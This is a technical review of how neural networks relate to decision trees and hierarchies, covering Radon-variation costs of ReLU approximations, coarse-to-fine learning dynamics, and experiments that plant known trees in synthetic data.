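A unit that contributes a·ReLU(w·x − b) puts a crease in the function, where the slope changes by |a|·‖w‖. Half the sum of the unit's squared weights, ½(a² + ‖w‖²), is at least |a|·‖w‖, and the two are equal when |a| = ‖w‖. So the measure in effect adds up the sizes of the creases. Its name comes from the Radon transform, which describes a function by its totals over flat slices in every direction, as in a CT scan. After some filtering and differentiation, each ReLU unit becomes a single spike in this description, according to *Near-Minimax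 Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2021).

With one input, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε has a slope of 1/ε. It has a crease of size 1/ε at the bottom and another at the top, so its total crease size is 2/ε. This total is 20 for a ramp of width 0.1, 2,000 for one of width 0.001, and infinite for a sharp step.

Kumar proves that a sharp axis-aligned tree has infinite cost for any number of inputs. A one-hidden-layer network with a limit on its total weight cost therefore can't get arbitrarily close to the tree, however wide it is. Kumar then tries three ways of smoothing the tree:

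| Version of the tree | Cost with one input | Cost with several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp splits | Infinite | Infinite |
| Ramps | Finite | Infinite if the splits use more than one variable |
| Sigmoids | Finite | Infinite if the splits use more than one variable |
| Gaussian blur | Finite | Finite, but the upper bound is exponential in the number of inputs |

Ramps fail with several inputs because of the corners. The crease from a ReLU unit runs in a straight line across the whole input space, while the edge of a box stops at a corner. The network has to cancel the rest of the crease with other units, whose own creases also run on forever, and the total cost of these corrections has no limit. Kumar bases this on a theorem by Ongie and colleagues about piecewise linear functions. (The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since the product of two ramps is curved where they overlap, but the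 same problem arises.)

The sigmoid result matters less for real data, which lie in a bounded region. Kumar measures cost over the whole of space, where the tree's soft edges go on forever. On a bounded region, as *Weighted variation spaces and approximation by shallow ReLU networks* (2023) explains, a function has finite cost if any extension of it beyond the region has finite cost. A sigmoid tree is smooth, so we can extend it by letting it fade gently to zero outside the region, and one of Kumar's lemmas then gives a finite cost. A network could therefore learn a sigmoid tree on the region at a finite, though possibly large, cost. This doesn't work for a sharp tree, because its jumps are inside the region.

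Gaussian blur replaces the tree's output at each point with a weighted average over nearby points. Kumar's upper bound on the cost contains the factor (3.84/σ)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and σ is the width of the blur. With σ = 0.1, each extra input multiplies this factor by about 38. The true cost might grow more slowly than this bound.

### Same decisions, different scores

To identify a box, a classifier only needs a score that reaches some threshold exactly when the input is in the box. It doesn't have to output 1 inside and 0 outside. Kumar shows that such a score is possible at finite cost. The score equals 1 throughout the box and falls off smoothly outside it, at a rate set by a parameter λ, so the rule "score at least 1" recovers the box exactly. Kumar proves this for a single box and expects it to extend easily to several.

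If the data are spread evenly, doubling λ halves Kumar's bound on the average difference between this score and the tree's output of 0 or 1. But the largest term in the bound on the cost grows as λᵈ, so with five inputs, doubling λ makes that term 32 times larger.

If only the decisions matter, a much simpler score works. It adds up how far each variable lies outside the box's range and negates the total. This score is 0 inside the box and negative everywhere else, so the rule "score at least 0" classifies every input correctly. With five inputs, it takes ten ReLU units and has a weight cost of 10, and shrinking the output weights would lower that cost without changing any decision. But both scores equal the threshold everywhere in the box, so a tiny error could push them below it. In practice, one would lower the threshold a little and accept a slightly larger region.

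Kumar also trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units to output 1 inside a five-dimensional box containing about 60% of the data and 0 outside it. Half the sum of the squared weights rose from 24.1 at width 8 to 119.7 at width 32 and 374.8 at width 256. Kumar takes this as an example of how a better fit can come with more complexity.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The sum of squared weights is only an upper limit on the Radon total variation of the function, and wider networks have more weights to add up. In a ten-dimensional version of the task, the sum grew with width even when Kumar compared networks at the same test error, so better fit can't fully explain the growth.

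Kumar also found that choosing the threshold on separate validation data, instead of fixing it at 0, could greatly improve the overlap with the true box without changing the network. Some of this improvement is expected, because the natural threshold for a network trained to output 0 or 1 is about 0.5.

All of these theorems concern networks with one hidden layer. A second hidden layer solves the problem with corners, much as in Biau and colleagues' construction. For a five-dimensional box, 20 ReLU units can make a ramp for each of the ten faces, and one unit in the second layer can turn on only where all the ramps are close to 1. The weights still have to grow as the ramps get steeper, so the network can't make a perfectly sharp edge.

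A network can thus make the same decisions as a tree while its internal scores behave differently. Suppose an input is outside the box in two variables. A tree rejects it at the first failed test, without testing the other variable. The ten-unit network adds up both distances, so changing either variable changes its score, even though bringing just one back into range can't change the decision. A surrogate tree that imitates only the decisions could have perfect fidelity here, but it would be a poor guide for anyone who treats the score as a measure of confidence or uses its gradient to explain a prediction.

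## Why broad distinctions are learned first

Neural networks often learn broad distinctions before finer ones, even without being told which are broad. Saxe and colleagues explained this mathematically for the linear network that learns the properties of the canary, salmon, oak and rose. The network is simple enough that they could solve the equations for its whole course of training, and the solution shows why broad distinctions usually come first and what could change the order.

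### How a mode grows

The network's mapping is a sum of four modes, each of which pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties. In the animal–plant mode, for example, animals have positive scores and plants have negative scores, and the property pattern consists mainly of a positive score for moving and a negative score for having roots. Each mode has a singular value, s, which measures the mode's strength in the data.

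For the seven properties from before, we can find the squares of the singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties: growing, either moving or having roots, and one of its own. It shares two of them with the other member of its group and one with each member of the other group. In the common mode, all four items have the same score, so we add the counts to get 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. In the animal–plant mode, the two groups have opposite signs, so we subtract the counts for the other group and get 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The bird–fish mode involves only the canary and the salmon, with opposite signs, so it gives 3 − 2 = 1. The tree–flower mode also gives 1. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1.

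Let a be the strength the network has reached on a mode so far, which rises from almost 0 to s during training. A signal has to pass through both layers, so if each layer has weight c along the mode, then a = c². Gradient descent changes each layer's weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − a, multiplied by the weight in the other layer. So τ dc/dt = c(s − a), and therefore τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Starting from a₀, the solution is

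a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/τ).

This is an S-shaped curve. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so a modest difference in s soon becomes a large difference in a. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final strength after about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε). Apart from the logarithm, this time is proportional to 1/s.

If all four items are equally common and every mode starts at a strength of one millionth, the formula gives these times:

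| Mode | Singular value | Time to reach half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 2.65 | 2.8τ |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 4.1τ |
| Bird–fish | 1 | 6.9τ |
| Tree–flower | 1 | 6.9τ |

At 5.5τ, the network has learned 99% of the animal–plant mode but only 6% of the bird–fish mode. The items' positions in the hidden layer depend on how strongly the network has learned each mode. The four items therefore start close together, separate into animals and plants, and then separate within each group.

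The stages also produce temporary mistakes. Here is what the network outputs for "can fly" once it has learned each mode in turn:

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Common and animal–plant | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For part of training, the network outputs ½ for whether a salmon can fly, although no training example pairs salmon with flying. It can't yet tell the salmon from the other animal, which does fly, and ½ is the guess with the smallest squared error across the two. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children saying that worms have bones.

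Learning broad distinctions first requires more than one layer of weights. A network with a single weight matrix can learn the same final function, but its modes follow s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) if they start from zero. Every mode then reaches half strength at about 0.7τ, and the network never predicts that a salmon can fly. In the two-layer network, a mode grows faster the larger it already is, so the strong modes get ahead.

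Small starting weights also help keep the modes from being learned at the same time. If every mode in the two-layer network started at a strength of 0.1, the halfway times would be 0.6τ, 0.8τ and 1.1τ, and much of the learning would overlap.

### Theory for nonlinear networks

The long waits occur near saddle points, where the error is almost flat but the network could still reduce it by moving in the right direction. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes this pattern for two-layer linear networks with very small starting weights. Between two transitions, the network's output is almost exactly the sum of the modes learned so far. The next mode is growing throughout this time but is still too small to affect the error noticeably.

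*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. It shows that a wide network can behave for long periods as if it had only one unit (a neuron, convolutional filter or attention head), then only two, and so on. A ReLU network that learns this way adds kinks to its function a few at a time.

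The cause of the stages depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the stages come from differences between the singular values of the data. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, they come from chance differences between the units' starting weights. A staircase-shaped loss curve in an attention model is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning features in order of strength.

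Other results come closer to the original ordering. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) studies two-layer nonlinear networks whose target depends on a few directions in a d-dimensional input. For one class of such targets, the network learns the directions in order of eigenvalue λ, largest first, each after a time of about log(d)/λ. This is the same inverse relation between strength and time. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training leaves the first saddle. In the best escape direction, one singular value dominates each of the deeper layers, so the network starts out close to having a single mode. It is harder to prove what happens after that, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle learning through the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

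### Image classifiers

In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017), Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues looked for this order in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They made confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes one class for another. When they placed similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the mistakes in trained networks fell into two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artifacts. Most of the mistakes fell into smaller blocks within these two. The networks had received the 1,000 labels but no information about groups.

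They then followed the confusion matrix of AlexNet, an early image network, during training. The large blocks were already visible after one pass through the data. After the second pass, the groups were better separated and subgroups were appearing. By the end, most of the remaining mistakes were within narrow groups, such as breeds of dog. The linear theory predicts this order, although a single pass covers 1.2 million images and the matrix can't show what happened within a pass.

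Alsallakh and colleagues found a similar pattern across the network's depth. When they trained linear probes on individual layers, early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer did. Separating narrow groups required deeper layers, whose features also took longer to settle.

They used this to redesign AlexNet, adding branches during training that made the early layers predict broad groups and later layers predict narrower ones. The correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%. This suggests the class hierarchy is useful to an image network, though some of the gain may have come from the more direct training signal that the branches gave the early layers.

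Training on narrow classes also teaches a network broad ones. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows that the usual loss for narrow classes equals the loss for the broad classes plus a term for mistakes within them. In the four-item case, −log p(canary) = −log p(animal) − log p(canary, given animal). A network that assigns equal probability to all four items has a loss of 2 bits, one from each term. Learning to tell animals from plants therefore lowers the loss, even though the network never sees those labels. But learning the finer distinction could lower it just as much, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the broad one comes first. The explanation has to involve the inputs, where broad groups such as animals and vehicles presumably differ in more ways that are easy to detect.

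### Language models

In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with three levels of categories. Every sentence contained words from categories M, N, P and Q, in that order. Q had 40 words, which were divided into two middle categories of 20 and four local categories of 10. The preceding words determined which local category could come next.

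In one model, saved every 1,000 steps, the global categories had formed clusters by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the local ones by step 134,000. Another 100 models, started from different random weights, learned to predict the categories in the same order on average. In one example from the intermediate stage, at step 15,000, the model's 40 most probable next words were exactly the 40 words of Q. But the four local categories were still mixed together, so the model made the same kind of error as with the flying salmon, ranking some words that never occurred in that context above words that did.

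The models were tiny, with one layer and four numbers to represent each word. The design also makes the broadest distinction the most useful for predicting the next word. The language has 170 words, so knowing that the next word is in Q removes about 2.1 bits of uncertainty, while each of the two finer distinctions removes one more bit. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models learned the global categories first because they were broad or because they reduced the error most.

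The results for real language are less tidy. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined 450 saved stages from a training run of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, retrained on web text for 400,000 steps. They wanted to know whether the model first learns how individual verbs behave and then generalises, or learns classes of verbs first. One comparison was between verbs of giving and verbs of motion. Both can come before "to the", but "gave it to the" tends to lead to a recipient and "went to the" to a place. For every pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's predictions for the next word differed.

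Differences between these two classes appeared 50 steps before differences between verbs within a class. For a second pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. The classes were furthest apart at around step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, but verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

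Jian and Manning checked whether the statistics of the text alone could produce this pattern. They built a baseline that counted which words occurred near each verb. With little data, its verbs differed in idiosyncratic ways, and the classes emerged only as the counts accumulated, the reverse of the order in GPT-2. So the early classes seem to come from how the network learns, at least for the few classes they tested.

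*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) directly connects the order in which language models learn distinctions to singular values. On a simplified set of children's stories, the strongest modes separated broad categories such as verbs and non-verbs, weaker modes added distinctions such as tense, and models learned the broader categories faster. The hierarchy it reports needs some caution, because its method produces nested groups whatever the data. It groups words by whether their scores are positive or negative on the first mode, then on the first two modes, and so on up to five, so each new mode can only subdivide the existing groups.

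There is also evidence that larger language models learn a tree when the data contain one. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed facts about eight invented entities into the training text of existing models. Only the shared properties showed which entities belonged together. Clustering the representations of a one-billion-parameter model recovered the entire tree after this training but not before. This extends the representation result of Saxe and colleagues to ordinary transformers, but it doesn't show the order in which the tree's levels were learned.

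### Features that make other features learnable

In the linear theory, every mode grows from the start, but at different speeds. In nonlinear networks, some features give almost no signal until the network has learned others. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) identified a type of target for which a network learns such features one at a time.

Suppose the input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, and the target depends on only four of them. If the target is the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, no one, two or three of those numbers are correlated with it, so the network has to find all four at once. In the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, z₁ has a clear effect by itself. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easier to find, and each later term helps with one more number.

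Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty of such targets by their leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to d for a leap of 1 and to dᵏ⁻¹ for a larger leap k. With d = 100 inputs and ignoring constants, that is a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the product. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a somewhat modified training procedure.

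Another experiment used a network with 300 hidden units and d = 100 inputs. The target was made of four products: z₁ alone, and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen variables. The error dropped four times, with plateaus between the drops. The network learned z₁ in roughly d training steps, the next two products in about d³ steps each, and the last in about d⁴.

Each of these four terms accounts for exactly a quarter of the variation in the target and splits the inputs in half, so differences in strength or breadth can't explain the order in which the network learned them. The network first learned the terms that were easiest to compute from what it already had.

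The hierarchy in a staircase is also different from a taxonomy, because the early features are ingredients of the later ones rather than categories that contain them. The learning order can even be a poor guide to the best tree. Take the two-term staircase z₁ + z₁z₂, which equals z₁(1 + z₂). A network finds z₁ first. But when z₂ is −1 the answer is 0 whatever z₁ is, so the smallest tree tests z₂ first and has three leaves, while a tree that starts with z₁ needs four. (A program that picks splits one at a time would also start with z₁, since testing z₂ alone doesn't reduce the squared error at all.)

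### When something else sets the order

A network can leave a feature entirely unused when another that is easier to compute is enough for the task. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks trained on images made of two halves. One class combines a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combines a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, so the two distinctions are equally broad. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. Their performance stayed perfect when the photographs were scrambled but fell to chance when the digits were.

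*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited this test and reached a less extreme conclusion. It treated the networks' strongest singular directions as their most important features and found that networks generally could attend to the photographs. So a network's output may depend on the easy feature while its weights also contain some information about the harder one.

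Frequency can also set the order of learning. Suppose a two-layer linear network is trained on only two items, each with one property of its own, and the first appears nine times as often as the second. The second item then takes nine times as long to learn under the equations of Saxe and colleagues, although neither item is broader than the other. In Jian and Manning's experiments, GPT-2 learned which verbs need an object within 100 training steps, verb classes later, and the grammar of relative clauses only after about 1,000 steps. The order was the same in three training runs, but Jian and Manning acknowledge that it may arise partly because more common constructions are learned first.

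The training method also affects the order in which features are learned. Muon, an optimizer now used for some large models, adjusts each update so that all its singular directions have about the same size, which removes much of the lead that strong modes have under gradient descent. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), features can then emerge in parallel, though the noise from training on small batches makes them emerge one after another again. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) found that sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights whose error stays low when they change slightly, can amplify minor features before major ones in the networks studied. This effect depends on the size of the starting weights.

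### An order is not a tree

Even when a network learns its modes strictly in order of strength, the modes need not form a taxonomy. One example is a dataset of a male canary, a female canary, a male salmon and a female salmon, in which each species has three properties of its own and each sex has one. Counting shared properties as before gives squared singular values of 8 for the common mode, 6 for species and 2 for sex. The network learns species first and sex later, and its learning curves look much like those for the taxonomy.

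But sex is not nested inside species, because a single mode separates males from females among both the canaries and the salmon. The four animals form a rectangle in the hidden layer, so a tree that splits by sex and then by species would describe the final arrangement as well as one that splits by species first. In the original example, the bird–fish mode was a distinction *within* the animals because it was zero for both plants. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at which items a later mode affects, since its timing doesn't distinguish them.

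The order in which the network learns distinctions also depends on which properties the data include. If the data included five properties for each sex instead of one, the network would learn sex before species.

Saxe and colleagues analyse several other structures with the same method. When the items form a ring, for example, the modes are waves around it, and the network learns the longest waves first. Learning still goes from coarse to fine, even though a ring has no branches. The longest waves also come in pairs of equal strength, so no place on the ring is preferred for the first split.

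A network can also learn a genuine taxonomy starting from the middle or the bottom. Psychologists have found that people often learn names such as "bird" before either "animal" or "robin", and Saxe and colleagues show that a linear network can develop a similar preference if categories within a broader group differ enough from each other. The four items produce this effect if they have seven properties. Three are 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for both plants, three are 1 for the oak, −1 for the rose and 0 for both animals, and one is 1 for animals and −1 for plants. The squared singular values are then 6 for the bird–fish and tree–flower modes and 4 for the animal–plant mode, so the network learns to tell a canary from a salmon before it learns to tell animals from plants. The items still form a perfect tree, because each of the finer modes is zero on the other branch.

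## Networks trained on data made from a known tree

Nobody knows the true tree behind a collection of photographs or web pages, or whether there is one. Researchers can instead choose a tree and use it to generate data. They then train a network on only the inputs and outputs and check whether they can find the tree inside it. Because they know the right answer, they can also tell when an extraction method returns the wrong tree.

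### A root that looks useless

Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, labelled their data with oblique decision trees designed to be hard to learn. The smallest such tree has three tests, r, a and b, each with the value 1 or −1. The label is a if the root test, r, is 1, and b if r is −1.

If all combinations of answers are equally common, knowing r alone doesn't help predict the label, while guessing the label from a alone is right 75% of the time. A program that picks splits one at a time would therefore start with a or b. It could still produce a correct tree, but with six leaves instead of four.

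The root here isn't a major feature in either sense used so far. It explains no variation in the label, and splitting on it doesn't reduce the error until the tree splits again. It matters only in combination with the other tests. For example, when a is 1 and b is −1, the label always equals r.

Banerjee and colleagues measure this with a local discontinuity coefficient. For a boundary that cuts through a region, the coefficient is half the difference between the average labels of the region's inputs on the two sides. For the boundary of r, it is 0 over all inputs but 1 in the region just described. In a larger tree, every test has some region where its coefficient is 1. These regions are largest for the root and shrink by roughly half with each level down.

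Their hypothesis is that jumps in the label attract jumps in the network's function during training, and attract them more strongly when the region is larger. The root should then attract the most boundaries, even though it looks useless at first.

The staircase argument from the previous section suggests how a network could find such a root. The label equals ½(a + b + ra − rb). The terms a and b each affect the label on their own, and once a network responds to them, the products ra and rb make r easier to find. By this argument, the network would learn the root last. Banerjee and colleagues compare boundaries before and after training, so their comparison doesn't show the order in which the boundaries formed.

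### A network whose boundaries can be listed

Testing the hypothesis requires a list of the places where the network's function jumps. Such a list is difficult to make for a ReLU network because the boundary of a later unit depends on which earlier units are on. Banerjee and colleagues therefore use a Deep Linearly Gated Network (DLGN), which divides the computation between two networks.

The gating network determines which units are on. It has no ReLU, so its layers compute η¹ = W¹x, η² = W²η¹ and so on. Each entry of ηˡ is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its gate is open when that sum is at least zero. Every gate therefore has a single flat boundary, like an oblique split.

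The value network produces the output. It has its own weights and starts from a learned vector u¹ that is the same for every input. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's result by a weight matrix and sets the units with closed gates to zero:

h¹ = g¹ ∘ u¹,

hˡ = gˡ ∘ (Uˡhˡ⁻¹),

where gˡ has a 1 for each open gate and a 0 for each closed one, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer. The input affects it only by opening and closing gates, so the output stays constant until the input crosses a boundary.

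Another way to see this is to follow paths that take one unit from each layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its gates are open, and nothing otherwise. It resembles a leaf unit in the construction by Biau and colleagues, which turns on only when several tests have the right answers. With four layers of 20 units there are 160,000 paths but only 80 boundaries, which makes it easy to list every possible jump. (In training, a steep sigmoid replaces the open-or-closed gates so that gradient descent can adjust them.)

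### Where the boundaries went

The main experiment used a tree with four levels of tests, 15 in all. The tests used perpendicular directions, the 16 leaves were equally common, and neighbouring leaves had opposite labels. The inputs were 30,000 random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions.

Banerjee and colleagues compared two boundaries by scaling each one's weight vector to length 1 and measuring the distance between the vectors, ignoring sign. Identical boundaries have a distance of 0 and perpendicular ones a distance of √2, or about 1.41. A distance of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees.

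Before training, the gated network had no boundary within 1.17 of any test in the tree. Afterwards, every test had one within 0.10. The table shows how many boundaries ended up within 0.3 of each test, for this network and for a wider one:

| Level of the tree | 20 units per layer | 100 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 13 | 27 |
| Second | 3, 5 | 4, 1 |
| Third | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
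| Fourth | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1 |

Random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so these matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. The network learned the planted tests from the labels alone, and more of its boundaries matched the root's test than any other, as the hypothesis predicts.

In the smaller network, though, 44 of the 80 boundaries weren't close to any test. The wider network had five times as many boundaries but missed four of the tests, while 27 of its boundaries clustered around the root test. Banerjee and colleagues blame the greediness of gradient descent, which pushes many parts of a network towards the same feature, and say the missed tests made the wider network generalise poorly.

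The crowding at the root may also depend on the design of the gating network. In a variant that adjusts each boundary directly, without a chain of matrices, all 15 tests again had a boundary within 0.3, but no test, including the root, had more than one. That variant had only 40 boundaries, which could also explain the difference. The evidence that networks find the tests is stronger than the evidence that they mark one test as the root.

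### Reading the tree back out

Banerjee and colleagues used the crowding of boundaries to recover the tree. Their procedure trains a gated network on all the data, groups similar boundaries with a clustering algorithm, and uses the centre of the largest cluster as the root of a new decision tree. The root splits the data in two, and the procedure repeats on each part with a new gated network until a part has only one label or too few inputs to split.

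Each test in the resulting tree comes from a separate network. The first network gives only the root, and the remaining tests come from dividing the data and training again. The procedure therefore doesn't show that a single network contains the tests in their proper order.

Here are the accuracies on new data for three planted trees, each with four levels of tests:

| Method | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 500 inputs |
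|---|---|---|---|
| Gated network | 96.1% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| Tree copied from gated networks | 93.1% | 88.2% | 62.5% |
| ReLU network | 90.6% | 82.3% | 62.1% |
| Support vector machine with a kernel | 76.5% | 66.8% | 62.3% |
| Conventional greedy tree | 57.3% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

A useful benchmark for these numbers is 63.7%, the best possible accuracy for a model that is given the answers to all eight tests at the bottom of the tree but not which one applies, and so has to go with the majority. With 20 or 100 inputs, the copied tree does far better than this, so it must have recovered much of the upper part of the planted tree. Banerjee and colleagues also report that the copied tree's tests closely match the true ones. With 500 inputs, no method does much better than the benchmark, even with a larger training set of 50,000 points. The networks mostly failed to find the upper levels of the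 planted tree.

The conventional tree was at a disadvantage because it could use only axis-aligned splits and chose them one at a time. But a method that trains oblique trees by gradient descent also reached only 84.9%, 64.7% and 61.3%.

### Ordinary ReLU networks

The ReLU network's scores of 90.6% and 82.3% are also well above 63.7%, so it must use the upper tests in some form. The scores are evidence about the function the network computes, but they don't show that its individual units line up with the planted tests, as the gates of a DLGN do. Banerjee and colleagues describe the boundaries of ReLU units as "bent hyperplanes", which they can't list and compare in the same way.

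*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), an earlier study of gated networks by some of the same researchers, illustrates the difficulty. In one small ReLU network with a single input, a path is active when the input is between 0.5 and 1.5 or between 2.5 and 3.5. A path in a gated network can't do this, because its gates always enclose one connected region. Even a tiny change to a ReLU network's weights can abruptly change the region where a path is active.

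The two kinds of network behave alike in some experiments. Lorik and colleagues trained both on points around a circle, with a target that varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. In both, many more paths became active on the slow half, and this pattern appeared early in training. Both took about 200 passes through the data to fit the target. A gated network whose gates stayed at their random starting positions needed more than 2,000, so moving the boundaries made learning much faster.

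On photographs, the gap between ReLU and gated networks depends on the size of the network. With a small convolutional design, the two scored 72% and 73% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. With larger residual networks, the ReLU versions scored 91% and 94%, and the gated versions 86% and 89%. So ReLU networks can do something useful that gated networks can't, or at least don't learn as well. Lorik and colleagues hypothesize that ReLU networks learn features in the same way as gated ones. This is reasonable, but boundaries have been directly shown to move to planted tests only in gated networks.

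### A taxonomy made from random clusters

In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) plant a tree of classes nested inside broader classes, unlike the planted trees above, which determine a label through a sequence of tests. Their data model comes from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies clusters formed by randomly filling sites on a grid. At a critical density, these clusters range from very small to very large. On a grid with many dimensions, they have practically no loops, so cutting any link between neighbouring points divides a cluster in two.

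To build the taxonomy, Brill and Carlson start with separate points and add the links one at a time in random order. Each link merges two groups. The merged group receives a latent variable, a hidden number drawn at random, which applies to every point in the group. The last link creates the root, whose latent variable applies to the whole cluster.

Suppose a cluster consists of three points in a row, A, B and C, and the link between A and B comes first. A then has three latent variables, one for the whole cluster, one for the group AB, and one of its own. C has only two, because it joined at the last step. The target that the network has to predict is the sum of a point's latent variables, divided by the square root of how many there are:

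target of A = (z_ABC + z_AB + z_A) / √3,

target of C = (z_ABC + z_C) / √2.

The network's only input is a point's position in a 100-dimensional space, where linked points are close together. It isn't given the latent variables or the links. To predict the target well, it has to infer from this position, at least roughly, which groups the point belongs to.

Simulating percolation directly in so many dimensions isn't feasible, so Brill and Carlson devised an equivalent algorithm that builds a random tree and its taxonomy together, in time almost proportional to the number of points. They generated one data set with a single cluster of 200,000 points and another with 2,000,000 points in many clusters, then removed clusters of fewer than 500 points from the second.

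They trained a residual network on each. It converts the position into a vector of 256 or 512 numbers and passes it through three blocks. Each block computes a correction with a layer of ReLU units and adds it to the vector:

x′ = x + W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

This running vector is the residual stream. The design resembles part of a transformer, but without attention.

Brill and Carlson compared the network with two simple methods. Ridge regression fits a linear formula to the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights. The nearest-neighbour method gives each point the target of the closest other point. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the target that each method explains:

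| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Residual network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The network learned something nonlinear. But the nearest-neighbour method, which Brill and Carlson use to estimate the best performance achievable in practice, does about as well. It does this without representing any classes, because neighbouring points usually share most of their latent variables. A high R² therefore doesn't show that the network represents the taxonomy.

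Linear probes trained on the network's activations predicted individual latent variables with lower error than probes trained on the raw coordinates. The advantage was smaller for latent variables that cover large groups, perhaps because a group's position in space already reveals much about them. Probes on the ReLU units inside the blocks did better than probes on the residual stream.

This supports the representation claim, with some reservations. The ReLU layers have four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, and about ten times as many as the input in the one-cluster network, so a probe has more features to fit. Even random nonlinear features could reduce its error, so an untrained network would be a better control than the raw input. The probes are also correlational, as Brill and Carlson acknowledge, and only interventions could show whether the network uses the information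 the probes detect.

### No progression through the layers

Brill and Carlson found very similar probe errors in all three blocks, for both broad and narrow groups. The only possible exception was a slightly lower error in the first block of the many-cluster network. These results don't fit a gradual descent through the taxonomy, in which we would expect early blocks to represent the broadest groups and later blocks to add narrower ones.

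They also tested whether the network built up the sum one latent variable at a time, starting from the root and moving down the tree. Probes for these partial sums showed no trend across the blocks either.

This is direct evidence that the network does not move down the tree layer by layer, even though the data contain a real taxonomy and the network predicts its targets well. It also differs from Alsallakh and colleagues' finding that separating narrow groups of photographs required deeper layers than separating broad ones.

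The size of the taxonomy limits how far the result generalises. A point in a cluster of 200,000 has about 560 latent variables above it on average, so a three-block network can't handle one level per block. It could still have handled the broad levels in the first block and narrower ones later, but the probes show no sign of this. The task doesn't require it either, since the target is a sum and the network can add the terms in any order. The result might differ for a deeper network, or for a task in which a later distinction has no meaning until an earlier one is made.

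### Trees of classes and trees of parts

Brill and Carlson distinguish their taxonomic hierarchy from a part-whole hierarchy, which relates things to their components. For example, a canary has wings, and a wing has feathers.

In a taxonomy, each input belongs at one leaf, and the path to that leaf lists its classes. In a part-whole tree, each input contains an entire tree, whose leaves are the pieces of that input. A decision tree follows only one branch, while a network that recognises a whole from its parts has to process all the branches and combine them. Showing that networks learn part-whole trees therefore does not show that they run decision trees.

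*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, the best-studied way to generate data from a known tree of parts. Each class label generates one of its m possible strings of s high-level symbols. Each of these symbols then generates one of its m possible strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network has to recover the label from the final string of sᴸ symbols. Strings that the same symbol can generate are synonyms, and no two symbols can generate the same string.

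Deep networks needed about n·mᴸ training examples, where n is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms per symbol and L is the number of levels. With eight classes, eight synonyms per symbol, pairs at each step and three levels, that is 8 × 8³, or 4,096 examples. The number of possible inputs is 8⁸, almost 17 million, and networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to that total.

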